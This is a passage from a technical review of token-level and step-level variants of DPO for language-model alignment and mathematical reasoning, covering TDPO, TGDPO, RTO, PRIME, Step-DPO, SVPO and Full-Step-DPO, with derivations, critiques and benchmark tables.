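TDPO1, the version with a derivation, produces much more diverse outputs than DPO but is barely more accurate. Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from the two later changes. The DPO baseline may also be weak. The Dr. DPO paper reported 63.6% accuracy for plain DPO with the same model and dataset, which would cut TDPO2's lead by about half if the TDPO paper also measures accuracy as the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. That is the usual measure, but the TDPO paper is vague about how it computes accuracy.

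Small models are useful for this kind of work because they take little compute to train, which makes it practical to compare many settings. In the IMDb test, the classifier's score is the reward by definition, so the trade-off between reward and drift can be measured exactly. The dialogue results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 rated DPO and both versions of TDPO at least as good as the dataset's chosen answers, and rated TDPO2 above the other methods on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. But the paper does not report answer lengths, so GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of these results. The model also had only 2.8 billion parameters and brief fine-tuning, so the results cannot show whether the gain would hold in a larger model that has already had extensive chat training.

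### Ordinary DPO, read token by token

In the same month, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues at Stanford published *From r to Q\**, which shows that ordinary DPO already has a token-level reading. Yang and colleagues give a compact version of the argument. Let V\*(s) be the most that a policy can expect to gain from s onwards, counting both the reward and the KL penalty, and let s′ be s with the token z added. For the best policy, the reward of a single token is

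r(s, z) = β log( π\*(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + V\*(s) − V\*(s′)

Summing these rewards over an answer cancels every intermediate V\* term. The only V\* term left is V\*(prompt), which is the same for both answers and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is exactly the DPO loss, with no KL term.

TDPO has a different loss because it starts from a different goal. Its Q is defined as if the reference model will finish the answer, whereas V\* is defined as if the trained policy will. The trained policy is what finishes the answer when people use the model, and RLHF is also based on that assumption. TDPO's KL term is therefore an additional regulariser, not a correction of an oversight in DPO, and it has to be justified by experiments.

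The Stanford result also gives every token a score, β log(π/π_ref), without extra computation. The score includes the change in V\*, so a token can score well for leading to a good continuation as well as for its own merits. With limited data, though, the scores are uncertain, because each preference pair constrains only their sum. In the two-token example, the rejected answer's log-ratios were −0.22 and −0.92, but DPO's loss would have been the same if they had been −1.10 and −0.04. Only other pairs with the same tokens in different combinations can help determine how the sum is divided between them.

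### TIS-DPO and TGDPO: a weight for every token

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) accept that DPO can be read token by token, but argue that it still ignores how much each token matters. (This is not the LD-DPO paper, despite the matching surnames.) The method counts as Chinese under the rule used here because the first author is at Tsinghua, but the work took place during an internship at Apple, where nine of the twelve authors are based.

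They imagine an ideal dataset in which every token of a chosen answer has the same expected reward, and likewise every token of a rejected one. Real data is not like that, so they use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another by reweighting them. The weights depend on token rewards, which nobody knows, and the method estimates them with two auxiliary models. One, π⁺, leans towards good answers and the other, π⁻, towards bad ones:

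w = k · exp( μ · log( π⁺(z|s) / π⁻(z|s) ) )

The number μ is positive for chosen answers and negative for rejected ones, and upper and lower limits on the logarithm keep the weights from becoming extreme. With k = 1 and μ = ±1, a token that is twice as likely under π⁺ as under π⁻ has a weight of 2 in a chosen answer and 0.5 in a rejected one.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models: giving one model contrasting prompts, fine-tuning separate models on the chosen and the rejected answers, and training one model with normal DPO and another with the labels swapped. The last worked best, but it requires three rounds of DPO instead of one. They report clear gains over other methods in harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation.

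The theoretical motivation is weaker. It rests on an upper bound on the probability that the chosen answer has the lower average token reward. This bound rises when token rewards can vary more, but a higher upper bound only allows for more noise in the data and does not show that there is any. The paper also describes TIS-DPO as TDPO with a weight on each token. This is not quite right, because TIS-DPO's KL term uses the reverse divergence and has the opposite sign, so the two methods affect drift in opposite directions. With every weight set to 1, TIS-DPO's margin in the two-token example would be 1.68, compared with 1.50 for DPO and 1.30 for TDPO1.

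*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, takes its weights directly from the Stanford result. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO and computes that model's score r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) for every token. It then trains again from the start, multiplying each token's log-ratio by 1 + α·r̂ in the chosen answer and by 1 − α·r̂ in the rejected one. A token with a positive score therefore counts for more in a chosen answer and for less in a rejected one.

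The tests used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Each cell below gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reward model that ranked the training answers is in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | TDPO | TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (PairRM) | 41.7, 30.4 | 40.7, 30.2 | 43.9, 34.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (ArmoRM) | 40.8, 36.2 | 41.3, 36.7 | 42.5, 40.5 |
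| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (ArmoRM) | 29.6, 23.2 | 30.3, 23.1 | 35.8, 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it (ArmoRM) | 40.8, 26.4 | 41.5, 27.0 | 43.0, 30.7 |

TGDPO leads DPO in every row, by about 2 to 6 points. But these win rates are not corrected for length, and on MT-Bench TGDPO fell slightly behind DPO in one of the four set-ups, at 45.0% against 46.3%. The gap was much wider after long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

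Zhu and colleagues scaled TDPO's KL term by 0.01 instead of the default 0.5, so the TDPO column, which appears to show no improvement over DPO, is not a fair test of the method. In the two-token example, a factor of 0.01 would move the margin only from 1.504 to 1.502.

The explanation of TGDPO's gains has two problems. The first is in the derivation, which leaves normalising terms that differ from pair to pair. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that because σ is an increasing function, adding a constant to its input does not move the maximum. This is true of a single pair, but over a whole dataset the constants change how strongly each pair affects the shared policy, so dropping them changes the result. DPO needs its Z(x) terms to cancel for the same reason.

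The other problem is the size of the weights. The published settings for the first row of the table are β = 0.01 for r̂ and α = 0.5. If the first DPO model makes a token ten times as likely as the reference model does, r̂ is 0.01 × 2.3 = 0.023 and the weight is 1.012. With weights this close to 1, TGDPO should behave almost the same as DPO at β = 0.1, the value TGDPO uses in its second round of training. Yet DPO at β = 0.1 scored 34.8% in the same set-up, 9 points below TGDPO. Either some tokens have very large log-ratios or the code scales r̂ differently from the formula. Until someone works out which, it is hard to credit the gain to token-level guidance.

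Token weights make most sense when the developer knows where the important tokens are. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), a group centred on Zhejiang University, developed *TD-DPO* to stop models from agreeing with wrong answers in therapy dialogues for autistic children. GPT-4.1 rewrote answers with as few edits as possible, so the two answers in a pair often differed in only a few words. TD-DPO raises the weight of the edited tokens in the rejected answer and lowers the weight of the shared ones, without using an auxiliary model. According to a human expert, the share of replies that did not agree with wrong answers rose from 79.7% with DPO to 89.0% with TD-DPO on a Chinese version of Llama 3, and from 87.9% to 92.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. The test has only 182 cases, so these gains amount to 17 and 9 replies. The answers also average only about 15 characters, and it is not clear that the method would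 work for an essay, where a better version may share few phrases with the worse one.

### RTO and PRIME: the log-ratio as a reward

The token scores can also be used outside DPO. Common implementations of PPO for language models give the reward model's score to the last token and nothing to the others, apart from the KL penalty. PPO then has to estimate how much each of several hundred tokens contributed to the score. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), Zhong, Shan and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, first train a model with DPO and then run PPO with β log(π_DPO/π_ref) as the reward for each token, a method they call reinforced token optimization (RTO). If the policy in the two-token example were the DPO model, the answer "b b" would receive −0.22 after its first token and −0.92 after its second, instead of the full −1.14 at the end.

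RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO outperformed DPO and SimPO. However, RTO brings back the reinforcement learning that DPO was designed to avoid, and adds a round of DPO before it.

It is not obvious why RTO should beat DPO. If the token reward and the KL penalty have the same β, the policy that maximises their sum is the DPO model, so a perfect PPO run would only reproduce it. A weaker penalty lets RTO move beyond the DPO model. At half the strength, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer by the square of the ratio π_DPO/π_ref, which exaggerates what DPO learned. The comparison with PPO supports the claim that earlier feedback helps, but a gain over DPO may come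 more from this exaggeration, or from any additional reward.

Work on mathematics applied the same idea to process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Such scores normally require step-by-step labels from people or from repeated sampling. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (December 2024) avoids these labels by training a reward model only on whether final answers are correct, with the score for a solution defined as β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. The score of a step is then the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. On MATH, this method beat a strong reward model trained on step labels from repeated sampling, while using less than 1/38 of the training data. The lead institution was the University of Illinois, with co-authors at Tsinghua, so this is not a Chinese variant.

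PRIME (February 2025), from an overlapping group led from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, brought these implicit process rewards into reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, an automatic check marks each final answer as right or wrong, and the reward model learns from those marks. Its log-ratios then serve as rewards for individual tokens, alongside the verifiable reward for the final answer. The reward model keeps learning from the policy's newest solutions, so PRIME does not simply pull the policy towards a fixed DPO model, as RTO can. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved the average on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the SFT model. That gain comes from all of the reinforcement learning, including the reward for correct final answers, so the token rewards account for only part of it.

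### TokenRatio: are these methods token-level at all?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that TDPO and TIS-DPO still fit a preference model over whole answers. In their view, both methods only redistribute a single label over the tokens, and neither explicitly requires the policy to make the best choice at each position. Their alternative, TBPO, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to tokens:

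P( z_c beats z_r ) = σ( S(s_c, z_c) − S(s_r, z_r) )

Here z_c and z_r are the tokens at the same position in the chosen and rejected answers, s_c and s_r are the texts before them, and S is either Q or the advantage from TDPO. TBPO is not a Chinese variant, since the work was led from Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

The description of TDPO and TIS-DPO is accurate, since both derivations begin with a Bradley-Terry model of whole answers, but it is less clear whether this is a defect. *From r to Q\** shows that a policy that fits whole-answer preferences perfectly is also optimal at every token position, so the objection can only apply to training on limited data. TBPO's data is no better, because its labels are also for whole answers. It assumes, for example, that the 12th token of the better answer beats the 12th token of the worse one, even if one is a comma and the other a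 number, although a correction for the different preceding texts weakens this assumption.

The assumption also leads to inconsistent probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the token probabilities to get the probability that one text beats another. For two equally good texts of ten tokens, every factor is 0.5, so each text has a probability of about 0.001 of beating the other, although the two probabilities should add up to 1.

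The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They also provide a test of the two older methods by a group that developed neither, though it has a competing method. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. TBPO-Q uses Q, and TBPO-A uses the advantage.

| Model | DPO | TDPO | TIS-DPO | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
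| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly half a point in each average, not counting variation between training runs. TIS-DPO is therefore hard to distinguish from DPO on either model. TDPO is better than DPO on Llama but not on Mistral, where it scored 28.7% on GSM8K, compared with 34.9% for DPO. TBPO scores highest on both models, and on Llama it still scored 68.4 without the correction for different preceding texts.

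Nguyen and colleagues also measured diversity, TDPO's clearest advantage in its original paper. On 100 held-out prompts, TDPO, much like DPO, had fairly low entropy and produced samples that resembled one another. TIS-DPO had the least varied output of all the methods they tried.

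## Step-level variants for mathematical reasoning

In 2024, several Chinese groups built variants of DPO around finding the step where a mathematical solution went wrong. A step is small enough to isolate a mistake, and a person or another model can judge it more easily than a single token.

### The first-error argument

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, June 2024) made the best-known case for comparing steps. It is a Chinese variant because its first author was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with co-authors there, at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen and at the company SmartMore. TD-DPO, whose first author is also called Lai, is a separate work.

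Proponents of step-level variants argue that training should start at the first error in a solution, because most wrong solutions begin correctly and standard DPO penalises those correct steps along with the error.

Lai and colleagues give examples of wrong solutions that begin correctly, but they don't count how many do. The premise is plausible for a model that already solves half the problems in a test, since such a model can usually begin a solution correctly, but less so for problems far beyond the model's ability, where the plan may be wrong from the first line.

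DPO penalises the correct steps of a rejected solution in some pairs but not others. If two solutions share their first seven steps word for word, those steps add the same amount to both implicit rewards and cancel, as Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) also note in *TPO*. But if the model wrote the two solutions independently, their wording usually differs from the start, and DPO does penalise the correct steps of the rejected one.

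Much of the damage from penalising correct steps in rejected solutions can average out across many pairs. Suppose the same correct opening appears in 60 chosen solutions and 40 rejected ones. Every pair has equal weight at the start of training, so the opening's probability should rise. Correct openings are more common in solutions that end correctly, so with enough data DPO should learn to favour them. Lai and colleagues describe the problem as noise, which does the most harm when there are few pairs.

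The two premises also don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a developer could instead keep the whole solution and give the wrong steps more weight, or run ordinary DPO on pairs that share their opening. Later variants do both. *CPL* (2024) argues that methods that look for the first error, including Step-DPO and one by Hwang and colleagues, may have more accurate preference labels but explore too little of the space of possible solutions.

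### Step-DPO

Let s₁ to s_{k−1} be the correct steps at the start of a solution, s_c a correct next step and s_r the wrong one that the model wrote. Writing h for the problem together with the correct steps, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log( π(s_c|h) / π_ref(s_c|h) ) − β log( π(s_r|h) / π_ref(s_r|h) ) )

The Step-DPO loss is the DPO loss with a longer prompt and very short answers. Both steps follow the same text, so the normalising term cancels as it does in DPO, which avoids the problem that TDPO had to solve. Xu and colleagues, who proposed Full-Step-DPO, object that Step-DPO is more a way of constructing data than a step-level loss, and the formula supports their objection.

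The derivation of DPO assumes that an answer has a reward, but the reward of a single step is not obvious. *GPO* (2025) addresses this by assuming that preferences between steps follow the advantage, the quantity that TDPO uses for tokens. Under this assumption, training on pairs of steps has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step's log-probability by exp(advantage/β). Step-DPO meets this condition only roughly, because its labels record whether a step is correct, and a correct step can lead to a dead end while a wrong one can be harmless.

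Lai and colleagues built their dataset in three stages. To collect errors, they gave the model problems with known answers, had it number its steps, and kept the solutions with a wrong final answer. People or GPT-4 then checked each solution step by step until they found the first error. Finally, the model itself wrote new continuations from the last correct step, and Lai and colleagues kept those that reached the right answer, using the first new step as the chosen one. Since a continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, they also had people or GPT-4 filter out incorrect chosen steps.

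The worked example asks for the smallest positive integer x for which x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. (The original wording, "a remainder of 2104", is impossible for a division by 12, but the solutions use this interpretation.) The model's first three steps correctly reduce the problem to finding −2505 modulo 12. The fourth step adds a multiple of 12 to get a positive number, but miscalculates −2505 + 12 · 210 as 30 instead of 15. The last two steps follow correctly from 30 and give the answer 6.

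In the model's new continuation, the fourth step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3, which is the right answer. The pair consists of the problem, three correct steps, this step as the chosen one and the faulty sum as the rejected one. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen step by 1 and lowers that of the rejected step by 1.5. With β = 0.4, which Lai and colleagues used for all but the 72-billion-parameter models, the margin is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313.

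The example also shows a limit of Step-DPO. Adding multiples of 12 is a valid approach, and the correct sum, −2505 + 2520 = 15, would also have led to 3. The chosen step switches to a different approach instead of correcting the sum, so the pair penalises the valid approach along with the arithmetic error. DPO has the same problem on a larger scale because it compares whole solutions.

Lai and colleagues trained eight models on about 10,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after, as a percentage.

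| Starting model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, 7B | 52.9, 54.1 | 86.7, 86.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | 51.7, 53.2 | 88.2, 88.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8, 55.8 | 88.2, 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9, 56.9 | 90.0, 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 54.6, 56.5 | 89.8, 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9, 59.5 | 92.2, 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7, 64.7 | 92.9, 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4, 70.8 | 92.4, 94.0 |

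The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so Qwen2-7B's gain of 1.0 percentage point means 50 more correct answers. Among the SFT models, larger ones gained more. Lai and colleagues suggest that large models have more unused ability after SFT.

The abstract highlights the last row because its 70.8% beat GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the same model already beat all three before Step-DPO, with a score of 69.4%. Lai and colleagues got that score with their own prompt, whereas Qwen's developers had reported 59.7%. The 9.7-point difference between those two scores is about seven times the 1.4-point gain from Step-DPO.

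With 5,000 pairs, DPO raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's score on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%, while Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. For Qwen2-72B-SFT, DPO raised the score from 61.7% to 62.5%, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. These results fit the claim that DPO wastes much of a small dataset. Doubling the pairs to about 10,000 added nothing to Step-DPO's score for the 7B model and 0.6 points for the 72B model.

Another test varied the source of the chosen step. The 7B model reached 55.1% when GPT-4 corrected the faulty steps, compared with 55.8% when the model wrote its own corrections. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording has low probability under the model, which makes it hard to learn. Most of Step-DPO's advantage at this size disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the corrections, which suggests that on-policy data mattered about as much as optimizing steps rather than whole answers.

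Results on competition problems were mixed. Qwen2-72B-SFT improved from one correct answer to three on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but Qwen2-72B-Instruct fell from five to four. Both models improved by about 3 points on Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition problems.

### Step-Controlled DPO: errors made on purpose

Step-DPO requires someone to find the error. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), from another laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, avoid this by causing errors after a point they choose. They cut a correct solution after a random step and let the model continue at a raised temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. They repeat this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden jump to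 a high temperature produced garbled text.

The rest of the correct solution becomes the chosen answer, and the wrong continuation becomes the rejected one. Lu and colleagues apply the loss only to the steps after the cut, but this doesn't change the loss, because the shared steps would cancel in ordinary DPO. The method is therefore DPO on specially made pairs, so any benefit must come from the pairs.

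These pairs locate an error less precisely than GPT-4 can, because the continuation goes wrong somewhere after the cut but its first steps may still be correct. Training may also correct mistakes that the model makes at a high temperature but seldom makes at normal settings.

For the main 7B experiment, Lu and colleagues combined about 18,000 such pairs with 12,000 ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. To control for the amount of data, they also ran DPO on about 30,000 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

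| Starting model | SFT | DPO, fewer pairs | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own SFT | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO scores best in every row of the table, but its lead over the better DPO run reaches 2 points in only one. On GSM8K that lead was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The results are also evidence against the claim that DPO does little for mathematics, since plain DPO improved MathCoder-Mistral-7B by 3.6 points. That is more than Step-DPO improved any model, though the starting models differ.

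Lu and colleagues also coloured the tokens of solutions by implicit reward. One solution incorrectly wrote "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and their model's rewards distinguished the faulty expression while the DPO model's did not. They show only a few cases, so these illustrate their explanation but do not test it.

### SVPO: a tree of possible steps

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents SVPO, a method from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. SVPO labels steps using Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the problem, each branch is a possible next step, and each path is a partial solution.

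The search repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, has the model write five possible next steps, and looks one step further. A completed solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and an unfinished solution scores 0. The search passes this score back along the path and averages the scores at each step. This average, the step's Q-value, estimates how well solutions turn out after that step. For instance, a step whose scores came from 6 right answers and 2 wrong ones would have a Q-value of 0.5.

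SVPO chooses the step with the highest Q-value among those on a path to a right answer, and pairs it with steps that lead to no right answer in the tree. About half of these rejected steps follow the same text as the chosen one. The others come from elsewhere in the tree, and the partial solutions before them may contain correct steps that do not cancel. Only about half of SVPO's pairs therefore avoid the fault described in the first-error argument against DPO.

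SVPO also adds a small value model to the policy, an extra output layer that predicts how good a partial solution is. V_c and V_r are its predictions for the chosen and rejected versions, m is the usual margin in implicit reward, and γ is the lead it should give the chosen one. Leaving aside the weights on the terms, the loss is

L = −log σ(m) + max( 0, γ − (V_c − V_r) ) + ( m − sg(V_c − V_r) )²

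The first term is DPO on partial solutions. The second trains the value model to rank them. The third keeps the two kinds of score on a similar scale, and sg blocks the gradient, as in TDPO. Chen and colleagues also add an SFT term and a term that fits the value model to the Q-values.

The search produced 56,000 correct solutions from 15,000 GSM8K and MATH training questions, without step labels from people or GPT-4. The models could run Python code while solving problems. The table gives results for DeepSeekMath-Base-7B. OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems.

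| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.7 | 56.9 | 27.5 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 28.3 |
| SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 34.2 |
| SVPO with search when answering | 86.5 | 67.2 | 40.8 |

SVPO beat DPO by 2.4 points on MATH. When its value model also guided a search at answering time, scoring several candidates for each next step, accuracy rose by another 7.7 points. This gain depends on a good value model. Without the term that fits the value model to the Q-values, the same search scored 56.7% on MATH, worse than SVPO without search.

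Chen and colleagues also tested how well the policy's implicit reward and the value model rank steps. The implicit reward was very accurate on training pairs but poor on pairs from new problems, while the value model was more stable. Step-level labels alone therefore do not prevent a model from memorising its training pairs.

### Full-Step-DPO: a reply from Singapore

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one and depends on GPT-4 or people to find it. Their reply, Full-Step-DPO, scores every step with a process reward model and trains on all the steps of both solutions. If r_i is the score of step i, that step's weight in the update is

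w_i = exp(γ r_i) / Σ_j exp(γ r_j) in a chosen solution, and exp(−γ r_i) / Σ_j exp(−γ r_j) in a rejected one

Here γ controls how much the scores affect each step's weight. Higher-scoring steps get more weight in chosen solutions, and lower-scoring steps get more in rejected ones. At the published setting of γ = 0.5, the effect is mild. In a rejected solution with two correct steps that score 0.9 and a wrong one that scores 0.3, the wrong step gets 40% of the weight and each correct step gets 30%, so the method still pushes down the correct steps.

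Xu and colleagues say that the method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches zero, but this is not quite right because the weights add up to 1. In an eight-step solution, each step would get a weight of one eighth instead of the 1 it gets in DPO. Part of the benefit may come from this correction for length and not from the scores.

To train the reward model, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions to each problem and label every step in a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Correct early steps in a wrong solution therefore get the label 0, which is the mistake that step-level methods are supposed to avoid. Xu and colleagues rely on the number and variety of samples to average out these errors. They found that more careful labels, based on several continuations after each step, changed accuracy by only about one point.

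They tested their method against DPO and Step-DPO, with these results on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

For the last two rows, they used the models that Lai and colleagues had released. They describe Step-DPO's gains as minimal, but its improvements of 1.2 and 1.0 points equal those in the original paper, from slightly lower starting scores. They trained the other two models on the published Step-DPO pairs, which neither model had generated. Lai and colleagues had warned against using data from other sources, so the weaker results for these two models are not a fair test of the full method.

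Step-DPO did worse on problems unlike the training data. On a set of Chinese university entrance questions, it lowered the accuracy of three of the four models, though by less than a point each. Full-Step-DPO raised the accuracy of all four by 0.5 to 4.7 points.

The DPO column is hard to trust. Lai and colleagues raised Qwen2-7B-SFT to 55.0% with DPO, whereas here the same starting model falls to 20.0%. The preference pairs and settings differed, but a drop that large suggests a poor set-up more than a basic flaw in DPO. Full-Step-DPO's lead of 0.3 and 0.5 points over Step-DPO on the two stronger models is a better measure of its benefit.

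### TPO and MDPO

Three researchers at Peking University developed TPO (tree preference optimization). It starts from Step-DPO's 10,795 pairs, for which full correct and incorrect solutions are available. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generates eight more solutions to each problem by branching off from the correct one, and ChatGPT scores all ten from −100 to 100, using the correct solution as a guide.

TPO adds a DPO-style term for every two solutions with different scores and gives more weight to pairs whose scores and ranks differ more. Like PRO, it learns from a ranked list, but it uses implicit rewards. It also multiplies the difference in implicit reward between matching steps by 1 plus the steps' similarity in meaning. This gives the most weight to steps with nearly the same meaning, although Liao and colleagues intend it to draw attention to the steps that matter.

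On DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, TPO raised the MATH score from 43.9% to 51.3%, compared with 48.7% for DPO. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it reached 55.5%, compared with 54.3% for DPO. Almost all of the benefit came from the list of solutions. Removing the list lowered the average over four mathematics tests by 2.4 points on Qwen and 1.2 on DeepSeekMath, while removing the step weights lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The TPO results are therefore better evidence for training on more solutions per problem than for step-level credit.

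It also lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on the coding test HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%, a larger drop than with DPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made the model lose coding skills.

*MDPO* (Lin, 2025), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, combines three kinds of preference pairs: whole solutions, continuations from a step where the reasoning becomes unreliable, and corrections of faulty calculations. It uses SimPO's loss. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MDPO scored 56.5% on MATH, against 55.1% for Step-DPO, 54.9% for SimPO, 54.6% for DPO and 54.2% before training. The comparison changes both the loss and the data, so it does not show which one helped.

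To find unreliable steps, Lin samples continuations before and after each step and flags the step if the share of wrong answers rises at all. Even when a step makes no real difference, chance will make the later share higher almost half the time. Many harmless steps could therefore end up as rejected examples.

For the calculation pairs, GPT-4 found and corrected the errors. Training on these pairs alone raised accuracy on MATH to 55.9% and on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers, from 42.1% to 45.5%. Step-DPO reached 42.9% on GSM-HARD. Despite the ablation in the Step-DPO paper, corrections from a stronger model can evidently work well, at least for fixing arithmetic.

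### Who supplies the labels, and at what cost

All six methods need problems with known answers. They differ in what else they require.

| Method | How it judges steps or solutions | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | People or GPT-4 find the first error | About 10,000 pairs |
| Step-Controlled DPO | No step labels, only a check of final answers | About 30,000 pairs, 18,000 with induced errors |
| SVPO | Tree search and a check of final answers | 15,000 questions, up to 10 trees each |
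| Full-Step-DPO | A reward model that learned from final answers | 32 solutions per problem, 16 pairs |
| TPO | ChatGPT scores whole solutions | Ten solutions for each of 10,795 pairs |
| MDPO | Repeated sampling, and GPT-4 for calculations | 30,000 pairs |

Step-DPO has the smallest dataset but needs a judge that is better at mathematics than the model being trained. In 2024, GPT-4 could easily serve as the judge for a 7B model. A frontier model may have no stronger judge available, and some later variants have the model judge its own steps instead.

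SVPO uses more computation instead of a judge. A tree can involve 60 rounds of search with five new steps in each, so ten trees could require 3,000 candidate steps for one question, although most questions should need fewer. Full-Step-DPO needs much less computation, taking 8.5 hours on A100 chips to make the reward model's training data. Step-Controlled DPO is the simplest to set up because it needs only sampling and a check of the final answer. TPO relies on Step-DPO's labels and also needs about 108,000 ratings from ChatGPT.

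No paper compares all these methods with the same starting model and budget, so the published results cannot show whether 10,000 expert labels help more than the same money spent on sampling.

### When the first error is hard to define

Unlike the solution to the remainder problem, many solutions have no clear first error. A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step, and checking only the final answer misses that mistake. Lu and colleagues examined 87 solutions with right answers by hand and found errors in only 2 of their 369 steps. Such cases are evidently rare in GSM8K and MATH, where guessing seldom gives the right answer. They should be more common in multiple-choice tests, and in proofs, where a final answer does not show that the reasoning is correct.

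Errors that the model later corrects are harder to handle. Suppose the model writes −2505 + 2520 = 30, uses the 30 in the next step, then corrects the sum to 15 and ends with the right answer, 3. Step-DPO would skip this solution because it checks for errors only in solutions with wrong answers. SVPO would mark the faulty sum as part of a correct path and could use it as a chosen step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses another model to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning corrects it.

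*Beyond the First Error* (2025) also labels the steps after the first error. It labels steps that build on a mistake as incorrect (error propagation) and steps that correct the mistake or make a sound new start as correct (error cessation). In the example, the faulty sum and the step that uses it would be incorrect, and the step that notices the mistake would be correct.

Step-DPO trains on the first error in a solution. If the solution repairs that error and then fails because of another, Step-DPO ignores the error that caused the failure. In terms of the theorem in *GPO*, a step's correctness does not match its advantage in such cases.

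The boundaries of a step are also partly arbitrary, so results for "step-level" training refer to units of quite different sizes. Lai and colleagues force the model to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. In SVPO, a step can contain an explanation, a piece of code and its output, and many GSM8K problems need only one such step. Lu and colleagues found that their method was not very effective for solutions written purely in code.

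These difficulties matter more for the long reasoning that became common in 2025, in which models try an approach, check it and often start again. An attempt that the model later abandons is not clearly an error. In Step-DPO and Step-Controlled DPO, the two continuations being compared follow only correct steps, so a model never learns from these pairs to recover from its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues also removed correct solutions that contained words such as "error" or "apologies". That was a sensible way to get clean data in 2024, but it discards the self-correction that newer models depend on.

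Finding the first error automatically also remains difficult. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels, and the best overall score for one trained with large-scale step supervision. This gives reason to doubt that automatic labels identify the right step. But Full-Step-DPO used crude labels and did at least as well as Step-DPO, so finding the exact step may matter less for training than the first-error argument implies.

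### How later work uses Step-DPO

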